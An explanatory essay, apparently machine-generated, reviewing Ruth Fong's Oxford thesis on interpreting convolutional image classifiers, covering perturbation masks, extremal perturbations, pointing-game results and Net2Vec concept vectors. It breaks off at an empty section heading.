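# Ruth Fong's Oxford thesis "Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks"

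## What the thesis asks and how it is put together

Ruth Fong's *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) is a doctoral thesis about how to explain the decisions of convolutional neural networks (CNNs) that recognize what is in a picture. A CNN processes an image by applying the same small learned filters at every position. In the 2010s CNNs became the usual tool for labeling photographs, and developers began to use them in medical imaging and self-driving cars. Fong works on the problem of saying why such a network gave a particular answer, which was much harder than measuring how often it was right. Her explanations are post hoc, meaning that she tries to work out what an already trained network does without changing its design.

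Fong wrote the thesis at the University of Oxford in the Visual Geometry Group, a computer vision laboratory, with Andrea Vedaldi as her supervisor. It is dated Michaelmas (autumn) term 2020. Her examiners were Andrew Zisserman and Antonio Torralba. Zisserman had written the 2014 paper on which Fong's first method builds, together with Vedaldi and Karen Simonyan. Torralba had helped develop Network Dissection, a 2017 attempt to match single filters to single concepts. Fong considers this one-to-one matching too simple.

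The core of the thesis is three conference papers, which Fong reprints as chapters, and a fourth work that was still a manuscript when she submitted the thesis. Two of the papers, from 2017 and 2019, use edits to an image to find out what a network's decision depends on. *Net2Vec*, from 2018, looks for human concepts in the network's internal activity. The manuscript presents a browser tool called interactive similarity overlays. Fong arranges the chapters by theme, so the 2019 paper comes before the 2018 one. She adds an introduction, a long literature review and a discussion, all fairly light on mathematics, plus two primers and an index of terms for readers new to machine learning.

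### What a CNN computes

The network receives an image as an array of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and passes the array through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, each filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays the grid over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the number underneath it, adds up the products, records the sum and moves on to the next patch.

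Fong's appendix, the *Primer on convolutional neural networks*, works through a one-dimensional example. The input is 1, 6, 5, 4, 1 and the filter is −1, 0, 1. At the first position the sum is (1 × −1) + (6 × 0) + (5 × 1) = 4, and at the next two positions it is −2 and −4. This filter is a tiny edge detector. Its output is positive where the values rise from left to right, negative where they fall, and larger in magnitude where the change is bigger. Because the same weights are applied at every position, the filter can detect its pattern anywhere in the input.

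The resulting numbers are activations, the responses of a part of the network to an input. One filter's map of activations is a channel, so a layer with 256 filters has 256 channels. (Fong also calls a channel a "filter," "unit" or "feature.") A step called ReLU then usually replaces every negative activation with zero. Pooling layers shrink each map, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small neighborhood. Each filter in the next layer takes all the previous layer's channels as input, so later layers can respond to patterns made of simpler ones, such as an ear made of the edges and colors that early layers detect.

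At the end, the network combines what is left into one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Most of Fong's classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Networks trained on it have 1,000 classes, many of them animal breeds and species.

A training program sets the network's weights, starting from random values. It runs labeled images through the network in batches and measures the error with a loss function. For a single image, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. With base-10 logarithms, which the *Primer on convolutional neural networks* uses, the loss is about 0.70 if that probability is 0.2 and about 0.05 if it is 0.9. The program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each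 weight would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats these steps many times.

That loss does not depend on how the network arrived at its probability, which is why accuracy can mislead. Suppose that most photographs of huskies in both the training and test sets have snow in them. A network that had learned to detect snow would do well on both sets. Its accuracy might match that of a network that had learned to recognize the dog, and the difference would show up only when someone tested them on a photograph of a husky on a beach. Fong mentions snow and huskies as an example of a correlation that predicts well without reflecting a cause. She is also concerned with fairness. Developers would want to be sure that a system does not rely on race or gender, and a benchmark score alone cannot show that.

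Researchers can read every weight in a convolutional neural network, but they lack a way to make sense of them. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in deep learning for images, has around 61 million weights. Fong uses it in many of her experiments.

Fong concentrates on image classifiers for two reasons. First, good ones were easy to download and run after AlexNet. Second, a classifier leaves more to explain, because it takes in a whole photograph and returns a single label, whereas a network that outlines an object pixel by pixel already shows where it has found something.

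### Three questions and a medical analogy

Fong asks which parts of an image a classifier relies on to make a decision, how it encodes concepts such as textures and objects, and how a person can easily explore its internal representation (the activations an image produces in it). She connects the three questions by comparing the network to a human body and her methods to medical tools.

Attribution means identifying the parts of an input, or the internal components of a model, that are most responsible for the model's output. Fong's perturbation methods address this problem by blurring parts of an image and measuring how the class score changes. Deliberate edits of this kind are called perturbations. The approach is similar to a skin-prick test, in which a doctor exposes a patient to one allergen after another and watches for a reaction, without needing to see inside the body.

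Fong compares her method for studying concepts to molecular imaging, in which doctors introduce a substance into the body and observe where it ends up. She shows the network many images of a known concept, such as dogs, and records which channels respond. Net2Vec turns those records into a concept vector, a list of weights, one per channel, that together detect the concept. She compares exploration to using a stethoscope, which is quick, always at hand and useful for finding where to look more closely.

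Fong offers the analogy to help lay readers, and it explains the division of labor well, but it makes the field seem slightly more advanced than it was. A doctor who sees swollen skin can draw on long experience of what swelling means. In 2020 nobody had comparable experience with CNNs, so researchers had to work out what a measurement meant as well as take it.

The analogy also matches a common distinction in the field. Black-box explanations relate a model's inputs to its outputs, while white-box explanations use the activations and weights in between. Fong classifies attribution heatmaps as black-box and concept vectors as white-box, but she applies the labels loosely, since some of her black-box methods also use the network's internals. Grad-CAM, a popular technique, builds its heatmap from the activations of a late layer, and her own image-editing methods find their edits by passing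 gradients back through the whole network. Someone who could see only the labels a model returns could not run either as designed. The two groups really differ in whether they explain the output for a given image or the representation inside the network.

The thesis includes an interactive visualization tool called *Interactive Similarity Overlays*. At any layer, each position in an image has its own list of activations, one number per channel. The tool compares two such lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity, s(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), where a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The similarity is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no active channel in common. It cannot fall below 0 because ReLU has removed the negative activations. When a user hovers over one patch, such as a dog's ear,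 all the other patches in that image and any others on the screen grow brighter or darker according to how similar the network's response to them is. Comparing one patch with the rest takes far less computation than comparing every possible pair. Fong uses the overlays to compare several layers side by side, to match up parts of different dogs, and to see which features survive when she rotates or rescales an image. The tool helps people form hypotheses but does not test them. Fong, Alexander Mordvintsev, Vedaldi and Chris Olah presented the work on October 25, 2021, at an online IEEE VIS workshop on explaining AI through visualization, according to the conference program (IEEE VIS, 2021). *Interactive Visual Feature Search* (Ulrich, 2024) uses the same cosine measure to search a whole dataset for patches that resemble the one a user highlights. Ulrich writes that the effort of setup has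 kept most interactive tools out of everyday research, and counts the overlays among the more lightweight ones.

### Understanding, trust and learning

Fong gives three reasons why people want explanations of AI systems. Some want to understand the system, much as a biologist wants to understand a species, from its typical behavior down to its internal workings. Others want users to trust it. Still others hope to learn from it, like the chess and Go players who study AI systems' games to improve their own. In her thesis, Fong aims to understand these systems, and she mostly reserves the word "interpretability" for work with the same aim.

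The sorting matters because an explanation can serve one aim and fail another. Fong again uses a doctor as her example. A doctor's short, sensible reason for a treatment may persuade a patient but leave out much of what went into the doctor's judgment. Similarly, an explanation that a company designs to win trust may be easy to follow but not faithful, meaning that it doesn't accurately describe what the model does. Fong finds this tension in all three kinds of work, but she thinks researchers who aim at trust need to be especially careful about it, since a producer's interests can conflict with a consumer's.

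In the introduction, Fong argues largely from high stakes, with a medical misdiagnosis and a car crash as her examples, and says that better tools would help people trust automated systems. She settles on scientific understanding as her focus only in the literature review. The two aims are compatible if people should understand a system before they trust it, which seems to be roughly her view.

The choice determines whom the methods are for, and Fong writes first for AI researchers and second for practitioners. She compares herself to a medical scientist studying a mouse model rather than a doctor treating patients. A chart in the introduction pairs each role in medicine with one in AI, matching healthcare workers with software developers and drug companies with technology companies. The chart lists only "TBD" as the AI counterpart to the British and American drug regulators. A hospital deciding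 whether to rely on a particular diagnostic network would find useful tools in the thesis, but no procedure for approving the network.

### Who proposed what

Each of the three published papers ends with a form in which Fong sets out who did what. According to these forms, Vedaldi had the idea of explaining a decision by editing the image. Fong turned it into a working algorithm, ran the experiments and made the figures, and the two of them designed the research and wrote the 2017 paper together. Fong proposed Net2Vec a year later, and she again built the algorithm and ran the experiments, while Vedaldi shared in the research design and the writing.

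Fong and Vedaldi worked on the 2019 paper with Mandela Patrick, an Oxford researcher whom Fong was mentoring and who shared first authorship equally with her. Fong and Patrick ran the experiments, and all three developed the methods and wrote the text. Fong did her part of the work as a contractor at Facebook AI Research, which is listed as Vedaldi's affiliation in the paper.

This order of events bears on whether the thesis is one research program or a collection of separate papers. The 2017 method edits only the image. Net2Vec works inside the network but doesn't edit anything there; it learns how to weight channels so that they pick out a concept. In 2019, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi applied the mask, a map of values from 0 (remove) to 1 (keep) that controls an edit, to channels as well as pixels. Their paper was the first to combine the thesis's two lines of work, and its starting idea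 came jointly from the two people who had each begun one of those lines.

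## Explaining a decision by editing the image

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017), the first of the thesis's two image-editing papers, defines an explanation as a rule that predicts how a model will respond to certain inputs. Much of the paper's argument follows from this definition.

Suppose a classifier f outputs +1 if it detects a robin in an image and −1 if it doesn't. One possible rule for explaining f is that it outputs +1 exactly when the image shows a robin. We can test how faithful this rule is by running f on many images and measuring how often the rule mispredicts the output. In this case, that is the classifier's error rate, so the rule would be informative only to someone who didn't already know that f was meant to detect robins.

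Under another rule, f gives the same output for any two images that differ only by a rotation. Again one can test it, this time on pairs of images, and the share of pairs with different outputs is the rule's error. Fong and Vedaldi then limit the rule to rotations of up to some angle θ. At θ = 0 it is true and useless. A rule for 30 degrees covers everything that a rule for 10 degrees does, so the most informative version has the largest angle at which the rule still holds. (Strictly speaking this breaks down, because many small rotations add up to a large one. They suggest reading the rule as a tolerance for rotation, or measuring the angle from an object's usual upright position.)

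When faithfulness is measured as prediction error, a computer can find explanations much as it trains a model, by searching a family of rules for one that is simple and has a low error.

### Why the gradient is not enough

The 2014 method of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman explains a decision with the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. Its heatmap is brightest at the pixels where a tiny change would move the score most. This explanation is also a rule that the output near an image x₀ is roughly f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·(x − x₀).

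That rule can be accurate and still explain nothing about the particular image. Fong and Vedaldi show this with a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, whose gradient is w for every image. Suppose an image has two pixels and f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂. The gradient is (3, 1) whether the first pixel is bright or black, even though a black pixel (x₁ = 0) adds nothing to the score.

The problem is that a gradient covers every small change to the pixels, but someone who wants to know what the classifier relied on is asking what would happen if part of this particular image were missing. To answer that, one can multiply the image by a mask m and take the derivative with respect to m at the point where the mask keeps everything. For a linear classifier, the result is each weight times its own pixel. In the toy example, the explanation is now (15, 0) for the picture (5, 0) and (0, 5) for the picture (0, 5). The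 problem is milder for real networks because they are not linear, but Fong and Vedaldi think it may explain why gradient maps often highlight areas where a person can find nothing relevant.

### Meaningful perturbations

A derivative still describes only a slight fading of each pixel. To learn what happens when a region disappears, one has to remove it, and then something has to go in the hole. Fong and Vedaldi wanted edits that look natural. They had no model of how images come about, so they used three stand-ins: a constant average color, random noise and blur. With a constant or noise, a mask value of 0.7 keeps 70% of the original pixel and takes the rest from the replacement. With blur, the mask sets the strength, from none at 1 up to a standard deviation of 10 pixels at 0. (The printed blur formula reverses this convention, and so does Fong's introduction to the thesis.)

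They then set up two searches, which they call games. In the deletion game, the aim is to remove as little as possible while making the class score collapse. Write m ⊗ x for the image x edited by the mask m, and f_c for the probability of class c. The search minimizes

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(m ⊗ x).

The first term adds up how much the mask removes, and λ sets how heavily that removal is penalized. The preservation game instead minimizes λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(m ⊗ x), so it keeps as little of the image as possible while keeping the score high. The two games can produce different masks. If a photograph shows two dogs, keeping one may be enough to preserve the score, but a deletion mask would probably have to remove both.

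The program searches for a mask by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used to train networks. It takes 300 steps, adjusting the mask instead of the network's weights. In one example, the learned blur lowers the probability of "flute" from 0.9973 to 0.0007.

In its simplest form, however, the search often finds small, unnatural patterns that make the network misclassify a picture that is still clear to a person. The objective rewards any drop in the score, whatever causes it. For a photograph of an espresso, one mask added swirls along the rim of the cup, and the probability fell from 0.9964 to zero. For a maypole, a mask left the pole intact but added sharp-edged shapes to the sky, and the score again fell to zero. These masks predict the network's response, so they are faithful by the paper's definition, but they describe its behavior on pictures it would almost never receive in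 normal use.

Fong and Vedaldi add two remedies. One is jitter: the program shifts the image by up to three pixels at random while it learns the mask, so a pattern that works only in one exact position stops paying off. The other is to make the mask coarse and smooth. The program learns a grid of 28 × 28 values and enlarges it eightfold, which leaves little room for fine drawing, and a second penalty charges for abrupt changes between neighboring values. The full objective is

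λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ‖∇m‖³ + the average of f_c over the random shifts.

They also settled on blur as the default edit, since flat colors and noise create sharp contrasts more easily.

The remedies assume that the evidence comes in a few smooth patches, so the method would poorly explain a network that relied on fine texture scattered over the whole picture. Fong and Vedaldi ran into a related problem when the two penalties kept the method from marking very small objects.

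### Spoons, bumpers and eyes

The best-known example is a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labels "chocolate sauce" with a probability of 0.610. The photograph includes a jar of sauce, but the learned mask highlights a spoon. To check this, Fong and Vedaldi manually blurred a box around each object in turn. Blurring the jar lowered the probability to 0.351, and blurring the spoon lowered it to 0.015. This is solid evidence that, in this photograph and under this blur, the network depends more on the spoon's region than on the jar's. They suggest that ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures contain more spoons than jars, which seemed right when they looked through some of them. This is a plausible guess, but they report no count.

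The thesis also tests a rival heatmap by editing the image. Contrastive excitation backprop, which sends a relevance signal backward through the network, highlighted the back bumper of a pickup truck. Blurring a box there raised the truck's score from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the learned mask cut it to 0.018. This shows that editing an image can expose a misleading heatmap, although the learned mask had an advantage in the comparison because it was optimized to lower the score under blur.

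A broader test partly addressed that worry. Fong and Vedaldi simplified their masks into on-off shapes and applied them to 5,000 images with all three kinds of edit. The scores fell quickly each time, including with the constant and noise edits, which had not been used to learn the masks. This test is also the closest they come to measuring the error rate that their definition requires, but they never report how often the masks, taken as rules, predict wrongly.

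The masks also suggested a general hypothesis, that animals' faces matter more to the network than their feet. Fong and Vedaldi tested it on 3,558 images from 76 animal classes, using existing annotations of eyes and feet and averaging the mask over a 5 × 5 window around each point. In all 76 classes the masks removed more at the eyes than at the feet, but the size of the gap varied a lot. The average mask value, which is lower where more is removed, was 3.82 times as high at the feet as at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times as high for bison. Each of those figures comes from fewer than 30 images.

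The weakness for artifacts also helped detect images doctored with faint noise to fool the network. The masks for these images look abnormal, and a second network trained on masks told doctored images from clean ones 93.6% of the time. Applying the mask to a doctored image restored the first network's original answer in about 41% of 5,000 cases.

### Extremal perturbations

The 2017 objective adds together a score, an area and a measure of roughness, and these have no common unit. Change λ₁ or λ₂ and a different mask comes out, with no principled way to say which is better. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, get rid of the trade-off by fixing the area in advance. For a given fraction a of the image, they look for the smooth mask of exactly that area that keeps the class score as high as possible:

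m_a = the mask m that maximizes f_c(m ⊗ x), among smooth masks with area a.

They do this for several areas and pick the smallest one, a*, at which the score reaches a chosen threshold. By default the threshold is the score of the unedited image. It may seem odd that a fragment could match the whole, but it often does. In a picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it, presumably because the blur also removed evidence for other things. (In this paper f_c is the raw score before the network turns scores into probabilities. Matching it doesn't guarantee the same answer, since another class's score could rise as well.)

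Gradient descent cannot easily enforce an exact area, so Fong and colleagues introduce a loss that sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with an ideal list of zeros followed by the right number of ones. For five pixels and a target area of 40%, the ideal list is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. A mask with the sorted values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 has a squared distance of 0.10 from it. A mask with 0.4 everywhere has the correct total, but its distance is 1.20. The loss therefore pushes the mask toward both the right size and values of 0 or 1. The loss has its own weight, which starts at 300 and doubles twice during the search. This weight is meant to be so large that its exact value hardly matters.

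Fong and colleagues smooth the mask with a new operation called "max-convolution", which replaces each value with the largest weighted value among itself and its neighbors. The usual method takes a weighted average instead, which flattens peaks. With neighbor weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, averaging turns the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, so no pixel is fully kept, while max-convolution gives 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. They prove that max-convolution leaves every 1 at 1 and that the result never changes more steeply than the weights do. In practice they use a softened maximum, because a true maximum passes a gradient to only one pixel at a time.

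Someone still has to choose the blur strength, the smoothing width, the threshold and the list of areas, so the abstract slightly overstates the case when Fong and colleagues write that these changes remove all tunable settings from the optimization. The changes do remove the need to weigh area against score, which makes the masks much easier to compare and read. At an area of 5%, the mask for a banjo shows the fretboard and the mask for an elephant shows a tusk. Larger areas include more of the object.

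Fong and colleagues also asked whether revealing more of an image always helps. For 98.45% of ImageNet's validation images, a larger mask scored at least as high as a smaller one, and they conclude that the network mostly adds up evidence steadily. The result supports this less strongly than it seems to, because the test compares only areas below a*. The standard areas are 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so if a* is 5% or 10%, there are no two areas to compare and the image passes automatically. The search also picks the extra pixels for their effect on the score. The result therefore shows that some additional part of the image nearly always helps, which is less surprising than if every part did.

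### The pointing game

To compare heatmaps, researchers often use the pointing game, in which a method scores a hit if the brightest point of its map for a class falls on an object of that class. A method can therefore score well by finding the object, whether or not the network relied on it. On about 20,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the 2017 method scored only 37.5%, compared with 41.1% for Grad-CAM and 51.0% for contrastive excitation backprop. Fong and Vedaldi had expected a low score because their method looks for the smallest informative part of the image. But a simpler method of theirs, which slides a soft-edged blurred circle over the image, reached 45.4%, so they attributed part of the low score to their own implementation.

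Extremal perturbations did better. The online and thesis versions of the 2019 paper give different scores. The thesis version uses masks that preserve the score inside and suppress it outside, while the online version uses masks that only preserve it. The table gives the percentage of hits on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, an easier collection, for two classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50. All rows except the second use the online figures. The RISE method combines the effects of many random masks.

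| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations (online) | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| Extremal perturbations (thesis) | 88.7 | 86.3 | 53.4 | 55.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Plain gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
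| Always the image's center | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |

In both versions, extremal perturbations score higher than Grad-CAM in the first column and lower in the other three. The two versions differ by up to 2.6 points, more than most of the gaps with Grad-CAM, so the ranking is weak evidence that either method is better. An on-off mask also has no brightest point, so Fong and colleagues had to add up masks of four sizes and blur the sum to use the method in the pointing game. The method is also slow. Each mask takes 1,600 steps, so the six standard areas take 9,600 steps for one image, while Grad-CAM needs a single forward and backward pass.

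### Could a smaller mask do as well?

Besides reporting scores, Fong and colleagues argue for extremal perturbations on the grounds that a single extremal mask gives information about a whole family of edits, because any smaller mask must fall short of the threshold. If that were so, one picture would amount to a very strong, testable claim about the network.

The argument is valid if the program finds the best mask at every area. If a smaller smooth mask, with area b, reached the threshold, the best mask of area b would reach it too, and b would have been the answer instead of a*. But gradient descent can stop at a mask that no small adjustment improves, even though a quite different mask would do better. The program also tries only six areas, so if it fails at 10% and succeeds at 20%, the true minimum could be 11%. Finally, the claim covers only smooth masks, though Fong and colleagues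 write it as if it held for any mask. They introduced smoothness to exclude the strange patterns that make small edits so powerful.

Anyone can confirm that the mask is sufficient by running the network once on the edited image, but the claim that no smaller mask would be sufficient is a conjecture, supported by one failed search at each smaller area on the list. More starting points and a finer list of areas would make it more credible, but wouldn't prove it. A proof would need a different kind of method. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, presents one called EVA as the first attribution method with formal guarantees.

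### Are blurred images a fair test?

In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) raise the more basic objection that a photograph with a blurred or gray patch is unlike anything in the training data, and a classifier's behavior on such inputs is poorly defined. The score may drop because the spoon is missing or because the patch is strange. The 5,000-image test doesn't settle this, since all three of its edits are artificial.

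Their alternative, FIDO, uses a generative model, a network that has learned to complete pictures, to fill the missing region with something plausible given its surroundings. Ideally, the classifier's output would be averaged over everything that could have been there, and the generated samples approximate that average. FIDO gives each pixel a probability of being kept, draws random masks from those probabilities, fills in the gaps, and adjusts the probabilities according to the classifier's resulting scores. It takes about a minute per image.

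On 1,000 ImageNet images, Chang and colleagues cropped each picture to the marked region, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier on it. Their score is lower when a smaller crop keeps a higher class probability. The 2017 method with blur scored 1.097, FIDO's search with blur 0.763, and FIDO with generated infill −0.092. Most of the gain came with the infill, although adding infill to the 2017 search gave erratic results, from 0.535 to 1.426 depending on a cutoff. FIDO with infill was bad at outlining objects, with an error rate of 57.0% over all 50,000 validation images, compared with 51.6% for FIDO with blur and 46.9% for a fixed box in the middle of the picture. Chang and colleagues reply that a small, informative region need not fill the box that a person would draw.

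The objection is a good one, but infill measures what a region adds to what its surroundings already imply, whereas blur comes closer to measuring what happens when the information is gone. If an edit removes a dog's head, a capable generative model, given the body, will paint in another dog's head, and the score may barely change even if the classifier relies on heads. Infill also brings in a second network that can make its own errors, and Chang and colleagues accept that their explanations can be only as good as the generative model. The edits to the spoon and the jar were both blurred boxes in the same photograph, so the strangeness of blur is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two drops in score than for either drop alone. In discussing edits to a network's channels, Fong herself suggests trying generated replacements in future work.

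None of this shows that the heatmaps help anyone. Fel reports that, in tests with actual users, attribution methods were enough to spot a bias in simple settings but of little use for understanding a model in complex ones. That finding is about attribution in general, but it fits the examples here fairly well, since the spoon is a simple bias that one picture can expose. One possible reason Fel suggests for the failures is that the models themselves may need to reason more as people do. Another is that a heatmap shows where a model finds its evidence but not what it has detected there. The chocolate sauce mask, for example, marks the spoon, but the network could be responding to the metal, the shape of the handle or the sauce on it.

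## Finding concepts inside the network and linking them to decisions

Finding out what the network detected in the spoon region of the chocolate sauce picture requires looking at its channels, but researchers disagreed about how to interpret them. Some thought a single channel could represent a single concept, with one channel responding to dogs and another to staircases. Others thought that many channels together encode each concept, and that each channel helps encode many concepts. Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about the brain. According to the "grandmother cell" theory, one neuron (or a handful) fires when a person sees their grandmother, while its opponents think recognizing her takes a large population of neurons.

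Fong reviews early evidence on whether individual CNN channels match recognizable concepts, and it was mixed. Zhou and colleagues showed people the images that most activated each channel and asked them to name what the images had in common. For about 60% of the channels in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fit the name. A year later, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran a similar experiment that looked only for parts of objects, such as wheels, and found that 75% of the channels did not consistently match any part. Fong thinks the results may differ because of the procedures or the training data.

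### One channel at a time

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the human judges with a formula. They built BRODEN, a collection of images labeled for 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels mark the concept pixel by pixel.

For each channel, Bau and colleagues find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed, and treat the regions above it as a prediction of where a concept is. They then compare these regions with the area people outlined for that concept. Over the whole dataset, they count the pixels that fall in both and divide by the number that fall in either. This ratio is called intersection over union, or IoU.

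Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04, a low threshold. Suppose a channel marks 100 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 100 pixels, and 8 pixels are in both. The IoU is 8/192, or about 0.042, so the channel counts as a lamp detector. For most concepts, chance would produce even less overlap, so the label is informative, but "detector" is a strong word for so small an overlap. If a channel exceeds the threshold for several concepts, it gets the label with the highest IoU.

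The best evidence for interpreting channels one at a time comes from an experiment with AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, conv5. The 256 activations at each position form a point in a space with one axis per channel. Bau and colleagues rotated the axes at random, so that each new "channel" was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, when it should have stayed about the same if concepts lined up with most directions in the space. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) likewise concludes that single channels are far more interpretable than one would expect of arbitrary axes.

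So a network's own channels are special, but a channel can detect dogs much better than a random mixture of channels does and still miss most dogs. Bau and colleagues accepted this, and expected many concepts to involve several channels. They set out to measure how closely single channels match concepts, not how much the whole layer encodes.

### Learning a concept vector

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) begin by arguing that at least some concepts must use combinations of channels, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than the concepts a network may need to make sense of a complex scene. For example, conv5 has 256 channels, but BRODEN has more than a thousand concepts.

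The argument is sound if the network needs all those concepts, but a classifier of animals and household objects may have no use for many of them. A test by Bau and colleagues also suggests that a shortage of channels isn't the only reason some concepts lack their own detectors. When they widened conv5 in a slightly modified AlexNet from 256 channels to 768, more concepts got their own detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 and 2,048 channels added few new ones.

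Fong and Vedaldi therefore measured how much combinations help. Their method learns each concept vector w from BRODEN's labels. For segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to a concept, the program turns each activation into a 1 if it exceeds its channel's threshold and a 0 if it doesn't. It multiplies these values by the weights, adds them up and passes the sum through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

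M = σ(Σ wₖ · [Aₖ > Tₖ]).

Here Aₖ is channel k's activation at a position, Tₖ is its threshold, and the bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The position counts as "dog" if M is above ½, which happens when the sum is positive. Suppose three channels have the weights 2, 1 and −1.5. If only the first and third are above their thresholds, the sum is 0.5 and M is 0.62, so the position counts as dog. If only the second and third are above theirs, the sum is −0.5 and M is 0.38, so it doesn't. The program adjusts the weights by gradient descent to make the marked areas fit the human outlines as closely as it can.

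Classification only requires telling whether the concept appears somewhere in the image. The program averages each channel over the whole image without any threshold, takes the weighted sum, adds a learned constant and applies the sigmoid. Fong and Vedaldi could do this for 1,189 concepts but could do segmentation for only 682, because BRODEN has no outlines for scenes and textures.

The two tasks also differ in the images they use. The classification program trains on equal numbers of images with and without the concept. Fong and Vedaldi train and score the segmentation program only on images that contain the concept. A segmentation vector for "dog" therefore has to distinguish a dog from the sofa behind it, but rarely from a cat.

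### How many channels a concept takes

In conv5, the learned combination matched or beat the best single channel for 75.7% of concepts in segmentation and 88.1% in classification. A single channel is a concept vector with one weight of 1 and the rest 0, so with perfect training the combination could never do worse on the training images. A worse result on new images therefore reflects the training more than where the concept is located.

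The failures support this. Of the 133 concepts for which classification failed in conv5, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and all but one had fewer than 100, so the program had probably learned details peculiar to those few images. Segmentation failed mostly on concepts with 10 to 100 training images or on objects that took up less than 1% of the picture on average. Later layers have a coarser grid, which makes tiny objects harder to outline, and segmentation's success rate fell from 91.6% in the first layer to 75.7% in the fifth.

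By the same reasoning, it's not very surprising that combinations of channels usually do better than single channels, but the size of the gain varied with how the network was trained. Combining channels made performance two to four times as good in networks trained on labeled images. It made performance five to six times as good in versions of AlexNet trained without labels, for instance by predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. Fong and Vedaldi take this larger gain as a sign that those networks spread concepts over more channels.

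The segmentation comparison is somewhat unfair to single channels, though. The threshold lets each channel mark only 0.5% of all positions, while a dog can fill half a photograph. Many channels together can cover more of the dog simply because there are more of them. Fong and Vedaldi found many images in which the best channel scored zero, often because none of its activations passed the threshold, and inferred that single channels don't respond strongly to a concept every time. That may be right, but a lower threshold might have rescued some of those images. Classification avoids this problem, since it uses no thresholds. (It has a smaller problem of its own. The single channel in that comparison is the one with the largest weight in the full vector, which need not be the best channel on its own.)

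To find out how many channels a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights, learned new weights for those, and looked for the point where adding more channels stopped improving performance. In classification, performance leveled off by 50 channels for most categories and at around 15 for scenes. In segmentation, it peaked at 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colors. Individual concepts also differ; Fong gives 8 channels for "person" and 64 for "airplane."

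These numbers are rough. For materials and parts, adding channels beyond the peak made segmentation worse, though giving the extra channels weights of zero would have prevented this. A better way of picking channels might also need fewer of them. Still, most concepts seem to need more than one channel and far fewer than all 256. Agrawal and colleagues found much the same in a 2014 study that Fong discusses. Most of their object classes needed a substantial number of channels, but some, including "person," did well with only a few.

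*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses a 16-channel version of Net2Vec as one of its baselines, on the grounds that 16 is the best number for objects. That is reasonable as an average, but 16 channels are probably too few for "airplane." The paper also studies local concept vectors alongside generalized ones. This is close to an extension Fong proposes in the thesis, which is to learn a distribution of vectors for each concept because quite different activation patterns may encode the same concept.

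Channels also contribute to more than one concept. About 15% of the channels in AlexNet's first layer were the best single channel for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and for at least 30 in classification. Some overlap is expected, since an even split would give each channel about 11 concepts in segmentation and 19 in classification. But many channels were never the best for any concept in classification, so the split was far from even. A channel that responds to several concepts may also be detecting one feature they share. Channel 66 in conv5, for example, responds to sheep, cows and horses, and seems to detect the torso of a grazing animal, which BRODEN does not label.

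Both methods are limited to concepts that somebody has labeled. In an example from Bau and colleagues, people described a channel as detecting windows, while the formula matched it to a "chequered" texture. A different set of labels could easily have led to a different description of the same channel.

In Net2Vec, Fong and Vedaldi found a statistically significant correlation, for 82.47% of the segmentation concepts in conv5, between how well a channel did alone and how much positive weight it got in the combination. Network Dissection's single-channel scores are therefore a decent guide to which channels matter for a concept, as long as the top channel isn't taken to represent the whole concept.

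### Grass plus blue minus green

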